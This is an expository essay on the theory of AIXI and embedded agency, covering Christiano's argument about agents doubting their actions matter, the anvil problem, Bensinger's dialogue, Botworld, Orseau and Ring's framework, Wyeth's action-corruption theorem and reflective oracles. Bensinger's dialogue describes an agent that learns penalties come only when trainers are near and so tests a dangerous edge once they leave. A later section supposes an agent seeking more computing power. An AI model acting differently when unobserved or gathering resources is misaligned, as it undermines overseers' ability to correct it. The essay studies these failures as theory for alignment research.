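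Another commenter pointed out that Model 2 also has to locate W1, so the full 10,000 bits can't count against Model 1. Christiano agreed that locating W2 takes substantially fewer bits once a program has located W1, but he thought the number was still large enough. If it were 500 bits, Model 3 would still have 2³⁸⁰ times the weight of Model 1. The exact figure therefore matters less than whether connecting the tape takes more bits than the shortest strange hypothesis that experience has not yet refuted.

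### Whether the strange hypotheses cancel

For every hypothesis that adds a reward after a certain string, there is another that subtracts the same amount. A commenter argued that the two should be equally complex, so they cancel and have as little effect as Model 2. Christiano had mentioned this possibility in his post and called it "outlandishly unlikely". A similar reply to Pascal's wager holds that gods who punish belief cancel out gods who reward it.

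The cancellation would have to be extremely exact. If the program that adds the reward is 120 bits longer than Model 2 and the one that subtracts it is 121 bits longer, the remainder is 2⁻¹²¹, which is still 2⁹⁸⁵⁹ times everything A could gain according to Model 1. Limits on rewards can also prevent cancellation. An agent that already receives 0.9 out of a possible 1 can gain only 0.1 from the hypothesis that adds reward but lose 0.9 from the one that subtracts it, so the pair gives it a reason to avoid the string. Strings also differ in how many bits a program needs to describe them, with a thousand 0s taking far fewer than a thousand irregular digits.

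The size of the remainder depends on the programming language that defines the weights. A theorem limits how much this choice matters for Solomonoff's predictor, but Leike and Hutter (2015) know of no such theorem for AIXI. Their paper, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and that for some languages AIXI is indifferent between all its actions. These results rule out a proof that strange hypotheses cancel in every language, but they don't show that an ordinary language would produce the behaviour Christiano describes.

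### What free actions pay for

More than a decade later, Cole Wyeth objected in a comment on Christiano's post that actions are basically "free" in AIXI's prior, which penalizes only the complexity of explaining percepts. Wyeth concluded that the argument applies mainly when something corrupts AIXI's actions, or when AIXI predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence. He also expected an AIXI with complete control of its actions to ignore the possibility that the environment computes them, because this possibility should cancel out of the expected rewards.

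Wyeth is right about the prior, but the 10,000 bits in Christiano's example specify where the tape connects to the world rather than what the actions are. Model 2 doesn't need extra bits for the actions either, because the short program that describes the universe already describes the computer in it. Model 3, unlike Model 2, also doesn't cancel out of the expected rewards.

Free actions do help when a hypothesis can leave the computer out. Another commenter imagined connecting A to a repeater that sends each output back as input. A program that copies the tape needs perhaps 50 bits, but one that ignores it must predict A's output, which requires A's own program or something equivalent. If that takes 20,000 bits, the hypothesis that reads the tape starts with an enormous advantage. Christiano replied that a physical simulation of the universe already includes a description of A. But an agent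 that sees only a repeater has no reason to simulate the universe. His argument applies only if the agent's percepts are so rich that the shortest explanation of them is a complete physical theory that includes its own computer.

Noise would also help Model 1, although Christiano's simplified universe leaves it out. Suppose random fluctuations in A's circuits determine some of its actions, and the percepts reveal which actions it took. Model 2 can give each random bit a probability of only 1/2, while Model 1 reads the bit from the tape. Each such bit halves Model 2's weight relative to Model 1's, so 10,000 of them would cancel a difference of 10,000 bits. This calculation is an inference from Hutter's updating rule and not part of the forum exchange.

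### If the computer ran exact AIXI

Christiano pretends that a physical computer performs perfect Solomonoff induction, which puts Model 2 outside the hypothesis class. The agent's actions affect what comes back on W1, so a program that ignores the tape must compute those actions from physics, and no program can do this for exact AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues observe that any environment that implements AIXI falls outside the class. Model 1 can still belong to it because it reads the actions instead of computing them. Wyeth draws the same distinction in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, noting that AIXI's action sequence is not lower semicomputable but that the percepts, loosely speaking, are lower semicomputable as a function of the actions.

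Neither author applies this to Christiano's models, but the result follows from the definitions. Suppose that everything outside the agent is deterministic, and that the percepts reveal AIXI's actions and form a sequence no program can print. Some programs that ignore the tape may predict the percepts correctly for a long time, but each eventually makes a mistake, and correcting the mistake makes the program longer. The combined weight of all these programs shrinks towards zero as the sequence continues. Model 1 makes no mistakes, so it eventually outweighs them, though not necessarily soon.

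Model 3 fails along with Model 2, because it too must compute AIXI's actions until the special string appears. Adding a reward for the special string to Model 1 instead produces a hypothesis longer than Model 1. If the addition takes 120 bits, the new hypothesis has 2⁻¹²⁰ of Model 1's weight, which reverses the ordering that caused the problem.

The argument still applies to exact AIXI in some worlds. AIXI's rule for choosing actions is uncomputable, but the actions it takes in a particular world may be very simple. If it presses the same button forever, a short program can predict all its percepts without reading the action tape, so AIXI will never see evidence against that program. This is the situation Hutter described in 2000, in which an agent cannot learn the effect of an action it never tries.

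### If the computer ran an approximation

A real machine would run a computable approximation of AIXI, so some program could simulate the machine and its surroundings and predict its percepts forever. Model 2 is then a possible hypothesis, but the agent cannot run it in full. According to one commenter, if A tried to predict its next percept this way, it would simulate a world containing a simulated A, which would simulate the world in turn, and so on without end. The commenter suspected that no computable approximation would ever consider a world containing itself. Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano answered a similar objection by saying that he can't fully model himself or other people either, yet he can learn a model in which human behaviour results from physical law.

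He did think that limited computing power might save the agent. If A can observe W2, it can check Model 1 at almost every step by comparing the wire with the tape, but it can check Model 2 at only a few steps, because each check requires simulating its own computer. A might then treat every unchecked step as a coincidence that Model 2 needs in order to be right. If A gives each unchecked bit a probability of 1/2, 10,000 of them are enough to remove Model 2's advantage.

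Christiano doubted that this would work, and thought it fragile to rely on an AI failing to realise something. He argued that a sane reasoner would give some fixed probability to Model 2 being exactly right, however many steps it had left unchecked. If that probability is one in a thousand, Model 2 loses about 10 bits of its advantage in total, not one bit per step. A might also be able to observe its own hardware. If it sees the circuit that determines the voltage on W2, Model 1 no longer predicts anything that physics leaves unexplained. To save computation, the part of A that searches for hypotheses might even use the fact that an algorithm produces A's outputs. A would then give some probability to Models 1 and 2 being equivalent, and evidence would eventually push it towards Model 2.

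Whether an approximation fails in this way therefore depends on how it treats programs it cannot run. Hutter's time-limited version can't consider a full simulation of its own computer. It may still find a rule that takes little computation and predicts its habits, but if the rule allows no exceptions, the first visible one refutes it. Christiano's argument is stronger against an agent that reasons about physics as a scientist does, accepting theories whose consequences it can't fully compute. Such an agent could have good evidence that its computer produces its actions and still be able to evaluate an action only by writing it on the tape. Christiano reported no experiment with a working program, so his prediction of erratic behaviour remains a conjecture.

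Another commenter proposed a hypothesis that keeps Model 2's physics but treats the symbol on the tape as an assumption about what A's program outputs, then predicts what the percepts would be if that assumption were true. The agent would know that physics produces its actions and could still compare them. Christiano thought that training might teach A to behave as though it held this hypothesis, but he doubted that A could come to believe it. The proposal also requires a way to reason from a false assumption about A's output, which the proof-searching agent in the five-and-ten problem failed to do correctly.

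Even an agent that settled on Model 1 would not understand its situation. In Model 1, the voltage on W2 always equals the action on the tape, whatever happens to the computer in the box, so the agent would have no reason to protect that computer. Some remaining belief in Model 2 would not make it more careful, since Model 2 predicts the same rewards whether or not the agent protects the computer.

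## 2012 to 2024: Damage to the agent's own hardware, and a repair

An agent with no reason to protect its own computer might destroy it just to see what happens. Critics of AIXI call this the anvil problem, because they expect a robot running AIXI to eventually drop an anvil on its own head.

### What the hypotheses leave out

AIXI evaluates dropping the anvil as though it would still choose the best action at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as believing that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

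The hypotheses can still describe many kinds of damage. In one environment, the robot's arm stops responding to the tape after the anvil falls. In another, all later rewards are zero, or the percepts stop. Each of these is a claim about which percepts follow which actions, so AIXI can learn it and avoid the anvil. But no hypothesis describes the process that writes on the action tape, so none can predict that the anvil would damage that process.

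Whether AIXI drops the anvil therefore depends on whether it learns in time that the anvil would end its rewards.

### Training AIXI to be careful

Bensinger (2014) argued in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI could not learn this reliably. He wrote the argument as a dialogue with Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI who proposes one remedy after another.

Xia first suggests a scanner that reports the states of the robot's transistors to AIXI as percepts, so that AIXI can learn how its body and its calculations are related. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories, because that assumption is part of its formula.

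Xia then suggests training AIXI by having a person watch the robot and lower its reward a little whenever it lifts an anvil or walks towards the rim of a volcano. AIXI generalises extremely well, so after training on eight dangers it should recognise a ninth. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict what its trainers think is dangerous, and would expect no penalty from a hazard they had overlooked. It might also give some probability to a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and accept a small penalty to find out. To prevent this, the trainers might have to make it expect a penalty about as large as all the reward it could still earn. AIXI would also learn that penalties come only when somebody's hand is near the button, so once the trainers had left, it would have good reason to test whether approaching the cliff edge still lowered its reward.

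Xia finally proposes adding programs that halt and treating halting as death. Bensinger objects that a program that has produced percepts so far is simpler if it keeps producing them. Xia offers the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 as a counterexample, since a simple program might continue it with 2 and then print zeros forever. Bensinger doubts that a robot's experiences before its first cliff would count down so neatly. He compares the robot to a person whose toaster has burned and cut him all morning but who still has no reason to think that making toast will end the universe.

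Commenters under the post disagreed about which program is shorter. One thought the shorter program predicts death, because a program that simulates physics treats the robot's computer like any other matter and needs extra instructions to keep the percepts coming after an anvil has crushed it. Another answered that every such program already singles out the computer, because it has to find the percepts there. Nobody calculated the lengths. Much later, Wyeth added that AIXI doesn't need Xia's remedy, because its hypothesis class already includes programs that run forever without printing anything more. He thought such a program could sometimes be the most plausible explanation.

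AIXI might also learn from the destruction of other machines. One commenter objected that watching a twin being crushed would give AIXI only another percept, since its own percepts would continue. Another replied that if several robots could read one another's percepts and an anvil crushed one, the others would read garbage from it and might infer that anvils would do the same to them. Bensinger thought AIXI could learn all about the computer that runs it but would regard it as a tool, like a shovel. This might be enough to make it careful, since a robot that loses its only tool can no longer earn reward. But Bensinger thought AIXI would still be too bold about changes unlike any it had seen, because it could not count itself among the machines that such changes had ruined.

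His alternative was an agent that also has hypotheses about where in the world its own experiences occur. He had no algorithm for such an agent, and he had Xia complain that "Let's be more naturalistic" is a bumper sticker.

### Two games about the agent's insides

Training can't help if success depends on something other than actions. In 2014 Soares described such a case in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots run programs stored in registers that other robots can inspect. The player programs a robot called Rob, which starts in the left square with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, stands in the right square with cargo worth $100. After five steps, the player's score is the total value of everything that robots in the left square hold.

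Omega will drop its cargo on the third step if Rob has committed to dropping its own. Omega can't simulate Rob's whole program, so it checks only Rob's first eight registers. They must contain a short, fixed program that drops the cargo and then waits for a turn. To win, Rob has to walk over to Omega, load this program, make the trade on the third step, pick up the $100 on the fourth and carry it home on the fifth.

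Suppose that Rob runs AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, and that the game can repeat any number of times with Rob's memory intact. AIXItl never wins, although a small hand-written program gets the full prize. AIXItl chooses only the contents of Rob's output register, which holds the robot's actions. The other registers contain AIXItl itself, which runs again on every turn, so Omega never finds the program it is looking for. AIXItl can decide to drop the cargo, but it has no action that replaces its own code.

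Soares conceded that one can always design a game to punish a particular agent, and that an AIXItl outside Botworld could write the winning program for Rob. But he argued that real agents are inside their worlds. Connecting AIXItl's output to all of Rob's registers would let the agent change its own code, but the result would no longer be AIXItl, and nobody could guarantee that it would still have a model of its environment after the first change.

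The Heating Up game, from Soares's 2015 paper, involves no code inspection. An agent faces a box that holds ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to do X requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot, so a hot agent gets nothing from either action. In an earlier version, Soares used a wary trading partner who refused to cooperate with any robot that warmed up, instead of a box.

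AIXI fails before it acts, because comparing P with X produces the heat. AIXItl runs every policy up to a certain length on every turn, so it would always be hot and always get a reward of 0. It would correctly learn that neither action earns a reward, but it could never learn that P would have earned one if it had thought less, because thinking less isn't one of its actions.

Hutter's framework can't express this game. The environment receives only the agent's actions, so it can't distinguish between two agents that write P on the tape, however much each has calculated. Adding the temperature to the percepts wouldn't help, because the environment would still have to compute it from the action tape.

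### An agent made of bits on the environment's tape

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already published a framework that could express both games. Their 2012 paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the boundary between agent and environment in two stages.

They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy it will actually have, which may be different. A computer with unlimited power still runs the code from outside the environment. Even in this setup, no agent can do well in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that reads its code, gives that agent no reward and gives every other agent a reward of 1 at each step.

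In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. The agent is then a string of bits on one of the environment's working tapes, and it gets only as much computing time as the environment gives it. Let π_t stand for those bits at time t, and let π_<t and π_1:t stand for their history before and up to t. The value of a history is

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) · [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)], summed over all possible π_t.

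Here ρ gives the probability of what the bits will become, u measures how good the history is, and γ_t sets how much step t counts. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no maximum at each step, because nobody outside the world chooses the agent's actions. A designer makes the only choice at the start, by picking the initial program π_1 with the highest value among all programs up to some length.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". It scores 1 for every step on which the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. To last that long, the square may have to learn and react to its surroundings, though the formula itself doesn't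 require either.

The Heating Up game fits this framework easily. A program that takes one prize without thinking scores 1 and a program that overheats scores 0, so the designer prefers the first. No program has to predict its own calculations, because the designer compares programs by what happens when the environment runs them. Orseau and Ring say that whether the best program reasons about itself depends on what its environment rewards.

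The difficulty now lies in specifying ρ, which must already contain the designer's beliefs about the real world. Orseau and Ring admit that they have very little insight into it. Soares thought their formula describes the problem facing an agent's designers but reveals little about how the agent should learn. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Their criticism seems fair, because the formula replaces AIXI's learning rule with a search over programs without describing the program the search would select. Even so, Wyeth wrote in 2024 that the framework may be the closest thing yet to a satisfying theory of embedded agents.

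### Souls, pain and cameras

Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. According to Wyeth, who discussed it with him, Hutter points out that people long believed in souls separate from their bodies and mostly managed fine. Hutter also expects AIXI to learn about its body by watching itself. A robot with a camera would see its own arm move, just as a person writing a note sees the hand and the pen. In a comment on Bensinger's post, Wyeth summarised the resulting self-model as covering all of AIXI's hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

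A reader pointed out to Wyeth that the comparison with souls has an obvious weakness, because people who believed in souls also felt pain. Wyeth answered that engineers could give a robot the same protection by connecting damage sensors to its reward. AIXI would not need to know what its body is, because it would start avoiding the damage signals long before it understood them.

Another reader thought this conceded too much. If pain keeps people safe, their survival doesn't show that an agent can solve the anvil problem by reasoning. People born unable to feel pain poke themselves in the eye to see how others react, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on injured feet until the wounds turn septic and they lose their legs. Wyeth agreed that a pain signal would be wise, but he thought a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single goal could learn to protect itself without one,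 provided engineers kept it safe while it learned.

Pain also has the limits that Bensinger found in training. It works for injuries that begin gently, but not for a fall from a cliff, which causes no pain beforehand.

### Missing probability as death

AIXI's mathematics may already contain an idea of death, if the amount by which its probabilities fall short of one is read as the chance of dying, and death counts as zero reward. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter use this reading to prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

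In an environment from Wyeth and Hutter's paper on ignorance, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the percepts end with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which is 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

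Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes always taking action 1 worth −2 and always taking action 2 worth −1/3, so the agent takes action 2, which kills it. Death still counts as zero, which is now better than anything the agent can get by staying alive. In ordinary decision problems, the subtraction would not change the agent's choice, because every option would lose the same amount.

The result also depends on interpreting the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter mention a common alternative that rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With the original rewards, always taking action 2 would then be worth 2, and the agent would choose it, ignoring the risk of death.

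An agent that has to learn its environment also faces the problem that it can never observe its own death. Suppose AIXI initially considers two environments equally likely. They produce the same percepts, but one kills the agent with probability 1/10 at every step and the other never does. Each step AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 100 steps, AIXI considers the safe environment about 38,000 times as likely, even if it is in the dangerous one and has only been lucky. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step converges to zero along the path it takes.

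This doesn't make AIXI believe that it is immortal. An agent that always chooses a safe action over jumping off a cliff never gets evidence that jumping is safe, so it keeps whatever estimate of the danger it started with. But an agent that takes risks and survives them lowers its estimate, so a few near misses with anvils would make AIXI more willing to take risks.

Even where this reading works, it covers only damage that ends the percepts or the rewards, whereas a blow to the head may leave an agent alive but acting badly.

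### Recomputing the past

Wyeth uses the term "action corruption" for cases where the agent chooses one action and its hardware carries out another. He and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn from such accidents, until they noticed they were assuming different definitions of AIXI.

Under the usual definition, AIXI follows the policy that is best from the beginning. This determines what AIXI does after every history that the policy can produce, but not after a history that contains an action AIXI would never have chosen. The natural way to fill the gap is to record the action that was carried out on the action tape, update on the percepts and choose the best action from there. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who watches a foolish friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The fact that the friend played badly is not evidence about the rules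 of the game. Similarly, if electrodes in AIXI's brain make it press the wrong button, it learns what that button does but learns nothing about the electrodes.

In 2024 Wyeth proposed a different way to fill the gap. His agent ignores the actions that its hardware carried out and remembers only its percepts. Before each decision, it works out which actions it would have chosen:

a*(e)_t = π(a*(e)_<t, e_<t).

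Here π is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The first action depends on no history, so the agent can compute it directly. It then uses that action and the first percept to compute the second action, and continues in this way up to the present. Suppose the agent chose 1 but its hardware carried out 0, and the percept e_1 followed. Plain AIXI continues from the history "0, e_1", while the recomputing agent continues from "1, e_1".

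The recomputation takes about t times as long, but Wyeth argues that approximating the agent to within a small margin is in principle no harder than approximating plain AIXI. As the estimates improve, the first action settles, then the second, and so on.

He also suspects that people are more like the recomputing agent. They remember the percepts of seeing their hands move and hearing themselves speak, and may have no separate record of the decisions behind those actions. He concedes that this argument is far from rigorous.

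### The equivalence theorem

The theorem describes the faulty hardware with a corruption function,

f(a′_t | a′_<t, a_t, e_<t),

which gives the probability that the hardware carries out a′_t when the agent has chosen a_t. It may depend on the earlier percepts and on the actions already carried out. If the hardware works perfectly, f gives probability 1 to a′_t = a_t.

One can also treat the fault as part of the world. Let μ be the true environment, which responds to the actions carried out. The environment μ_f receives the chosen actions, corrupts them according to f and passes the result to μ:

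μ_f(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Σ μ(e_1:t || a′_1:t) · Π f(a′_i | a′_<i, a_i, e_<i).

The sum runs over all action sequences a′_1:t that the hardware might carry out, and the product runs over the steps i from 1 to t.

By Wyeth's theorem, the recomputing agent with faulty hardware in μ receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as plain AIXI with perfect hardware in μ_f, so the two have the same expected reward.

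The proof is for a fixed sequence of percepts e_1:t. The recomputing agent ignores what its hardware did, so at each step i it chooses a*(e)_i. The hardware then carries out a′_i with probability f(a′_i | a′_<i, a*(e)_i, e_<i). The product of these probabilities and μ(e_1:t || a′_1:t) is the joint probability of the percepts and one particular sequence a′_1:t. Summing over all such sequences gives μ_f(e_1:t || a*(e)_1:t), by the definition of μ_f. Plain AIXI in μ_f has perfect hardware and would also choose a*(e)_1:t when it sees these percepts, so it receives them with the same probability.

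The proof fails for an agent that remembers what its hardware did, because its choice at step i would depend on the earlier corrupted actions and so would differ from one term of the sum to another.

If μ and f are computable, μ_f belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class, and the recomputing agent can learn it like any other environment. Wyeth concludes that the agent handles computable action corruption optimally. But it is optimal only in the same sense as AIXI, and like AIXI it may never try the action that would have revealed a better option.

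### A room with radiation

A small example shows how the two agents differ. Each day the agent may stay outside, for a reward of 0.6, or enter a room with two buttons. Button 1 gives a reward of 1 and button 0 gives none. Radiation in the room disturbs the agent's circuits, so nine times in ten, when it chooses button 1, it presses button 0 instead. Entering the room and choosing button 1 therefore yields an average reward of only 0.1 a day.

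Both agents start with two hypotheses. Under the first, which has a weight of 0.99, action 1 in the room always pays. Under the second, which has a weight of 0.01, action 1 pays one time in ten. Action 0 pays nothing under either hypothesis. Going in appears to be worth 0.991, so both agents go in, choose 1 and most likely get nothing.

| After a failed visit | Plain AIXI | Recomputing agent |
|---|---|---|
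| Action in the history | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 |
| "Action 1 always pays" | Still fits | Refuted |
| Expected reward for going in again | 0.991 | 0.1 |

Plain AIXI sees that it pressed 0 and got nothing, as both hypotheses predicted, so the weights don't change. It plans to press 1 tomorrow and expects to succeed. On the rare days when the press goes through, it gets its reward, and the weight of the second hypothesis falls by a factor of about ten. So plain AIXI becomes more confident over time, while losing an average of 0.5 a day compared with staying outside.

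The recomputing agent sees that it chose 1 and got nothing. This refutes the first hypothesis, and the agent stays outside from then on. It needs about 1.1 visits on average to reach its first failure. An agent with AIXI's full hypothesis class might go back several times, since it would also consider environments where only the first few visits fail.

The agent could just as well believe that the buttons in that room are unreliable as that radiation affects its circuits.

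### From brain surgery to anvils

Wyeth's answer to the anvil problem depends on engineers preparing the agent before they give it powerful limbs. They show it plenty of data about the world and interfere harmlessly with its hardware. The agent sees that its arm sometimes fails to carry out the action it chose, and that these failures follow the same physical laws as everything else. A hypothesis that already contains those laws needs few extra bits to describe the failures, so it gains weight. Using the same laws, the agent predicts that crushing its computer would corrupt every later action, perhaps with zero reward forever, so it leaves the anvil alone.

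The agent's computer produces its actions even when the hardware is undamaged, which revives Christiano's worry that the agent will conclude its choices do nothing. Wyeth expects the agent to avoid this when its hardware is working. Its actions are then hard to predict from physics, while the recomputed actions always match the ones it took, so hypotheses that read actions from the tape should do better. He gives this as an intuition, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

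### What the repair does not cover

The theorem assumes that the agent computes AIXI's choices exactly, which no physical machine can do. A real machine would use approximations that improve with more computing time. When it recomputed its past actions with a better approximation, it would find that some were mistakes, and it might treat them as corrupted. It might then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption and try to get more of it. Wyeth thinks this could happen under some methods of approximation, but he couldn't prove it, because the estimates may be unstable while they converge.

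Gaining computing power may also be harder to understand than losing it. One reader argued that an agent with an approximate model of itself can predict the effects of damage, but not what it would do if it were ten times as intelligent and then improved itself again. Wyeth agreed that the question is open.

The agent discovers that it depends on hardware only when something goes wrong. It may see other computers and never infer that it runs on one. Wyeth couldn't think of a case where this would do practical harm, though he wasn't certain. He also thinks the agent can't reason about what its own existence implies about the world.

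Corrupted memory is a separate problem, since the recomputation starts from the percepts the agent remembers. The function f changes the agent's actions but not those percepts. If radiation altered the percepts too, the agent would reconstruct the wrong past, and the theorem wouldn't apply. In Orseau and Ring's framework, the environment can rewrite memory as easily as anything else.

The two games also remain unsolved. In Botworld, Rob's hardware carries out every action correctly, so there is no corruption to learn from, and the recomputing agent still has no action that changes its registers. In the Heating Up game, the recomputing agent would, if anything, do worse than plain AIXI, because recomputing the past takes more calculation and produces more heat.

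## 2015 to 2025: Enlarging the hypothesis class until it contains the agent

Wyeth's repair changes what AIXI remembers but leaves its hypothesis class the same. That class still excludes worlds where a second AIXI determines the percepts, because no program can compute AIXI's choices. In 2015, a group of researchers, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, began enlarging the class to include the agent itself.

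### Two AIXI agents and two pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. Even wins if the pennies match, and Odd wins if they differ.

Suppose both players are AIXI agents and the game goes on forever. Each player is part of the other's environment, since each one's rewards depend on what the other shows. Each player's true environment is then generally outside its own hypothesis class, so the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that either will predict well. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment, which can't be true of both players here.

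Game theorists already knew this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and always choose the best response to their beliefs about one another. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others' policies, play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small margin ε by changing only their own policy.

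The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Small examples are easy to find, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until a certain step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects this of an opponent does best to cooperate for a while and then defect forever, which is another policy in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

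Giving everyone more computing power doesn't help, because the diagonal argument applies at every level. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that an oracle which always gives the same answer to the same question cannot compute the forecasts of the best predictor for its own class.

### What a reflective oracle answers

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this regress with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. Christiano had written the argument about existential despair four years earlier.

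The programs in their theory can flip coins and query the oracle. A query consists of a program M and a number p between 0 and 1, and it means roughly "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may query the same oracle, so some queries concern the oracle's own answers. In its general form, the definition has three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
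- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.
- Otherwise the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

If M always outputs 0 or 1, the third rule applies only when the probability that M outputs 1 is exactly p. It can also apply to a range of values of p if M might run forever. For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5, but the rules don't determine its answers in between.

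Kusum uses a stricter version in which each program has a single crossover point q. The oracle answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above it, and may randomise only at q. In the example, q could be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. If q is 0.4, the oracle treats M as a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, which divides the missing probability of 0.2 equally between the two outputs.

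### A program that does the opposite

The obvious test is a program M that queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then outputs the opposite of the answer. M needs its own source code, which a standard programming technique provides.

Let s be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M then outputs 1 with probability 1 − s.

If s is greater than 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability less than 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 0, so s is 0, a contradiction. If s is less than 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 1, which is also a contradiction. So s must be 1/2. M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules let the oracle randomise in this case. Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin.

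The coin's bias depends on the query. If M asks about a threshold of 0.7 and does the opposite, the same reasoning gives s = 0.3, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

A more elaborate program might query the oracle 1,001 times and output the opposite of the majority answer. But if each answer is an independent toss of a fair coin, the majority is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the program again outputs 1 with probability 1/2. To contradict the oracle, a program would need the exact value of s, which it cannot determine from any finite number of answers.

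### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle has to satisfy the rules for all programs at once, including programs that query it about one another in a circle. Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have Nash equilibria, to prove that such an oracle exists.

A graph shows the idea for a single program, M. The horizontal axis is s, the probability that the oracle answers 1, and the vertical axis is the probability that M outputs 1. M determines one curve. If M outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, this curve is a straight line falling from 1 to 0. The oracle's rules determine a second curve, which runs up the left side from 0 to p, crosses to the right side at height p, and continues up to 1. A consistent oracle corresponds to a point where the two curves meet.

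The two curves must meet because neither has a gap. The program's output probability changes smoothly with s, and the other curve has a horizontal part joining its two vertical parts because randomising is allowed. If it were not, only the vertical parts would remain, and when p is 1/2 the falling line would pass between them without touching either.

To cover all programs at once, the proof uses two infinite lists. One gives the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query, and the other gives each program's probability of outputting 1. Any pair of lists determines its permitted successors, which are the pairs that combine new answers allowed by the rules with what each program would do one step of computation later. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some pair is among its own permitted successors. That pair describes a reflective oracle, but the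 proof gives no method for finding it.

### Pennies with an oracle

An agent can make a decision with a single query. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the world with the agent's action set to a, and let u measure the value of the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected value and below 1/2 if action 0 does. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. If action 0 pays $20, action 1 pays $15 and $100 has a value of 1, then the probability is 0.475, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20. If the two actions have equal value, the oracle may give either answer, and both actions are optimal.

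Suppose Even and Odd both decide in this way, where 1 means heads and 0 means tails. Even shows heads with probability s_E and Odd with probability s_O. Even's chance of winning is s_O if it shows heads and 1 − s_O if it shows tails, so Even's version of E outputs 1 with probability s_O. By the same calculation, Odd's version outputs 1 with probability 1 − s_E.

If s_O were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 to Even, making s_E equal to 1. It would then have to answer 0 to Odd, making s_O equal to 0. If s_O were below 1/2, the same steps would make it equal to 1. So s_O must be 1/2, and a similar argument shows that s_E must be too. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. All the randomness comes from the oracle, and neither agent contains a rule for tossing a coin.

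The result holds for any game of this kind with a finite number of players. The agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their queries follow its rules. Classical game theory starts with a list of players, but here an opponent is an ordinary part of W. The agent's own action is still an input to W. Fallenstein and colleagues chose this setup to implement causal decision theory. As a result, two copies of the agent defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma.

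### Reflective AIXI

These agents are given the program that describes the world. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) added learning. Its predictor considers every program that takes the bits so far, may query the oracle, and outputs the next bit.

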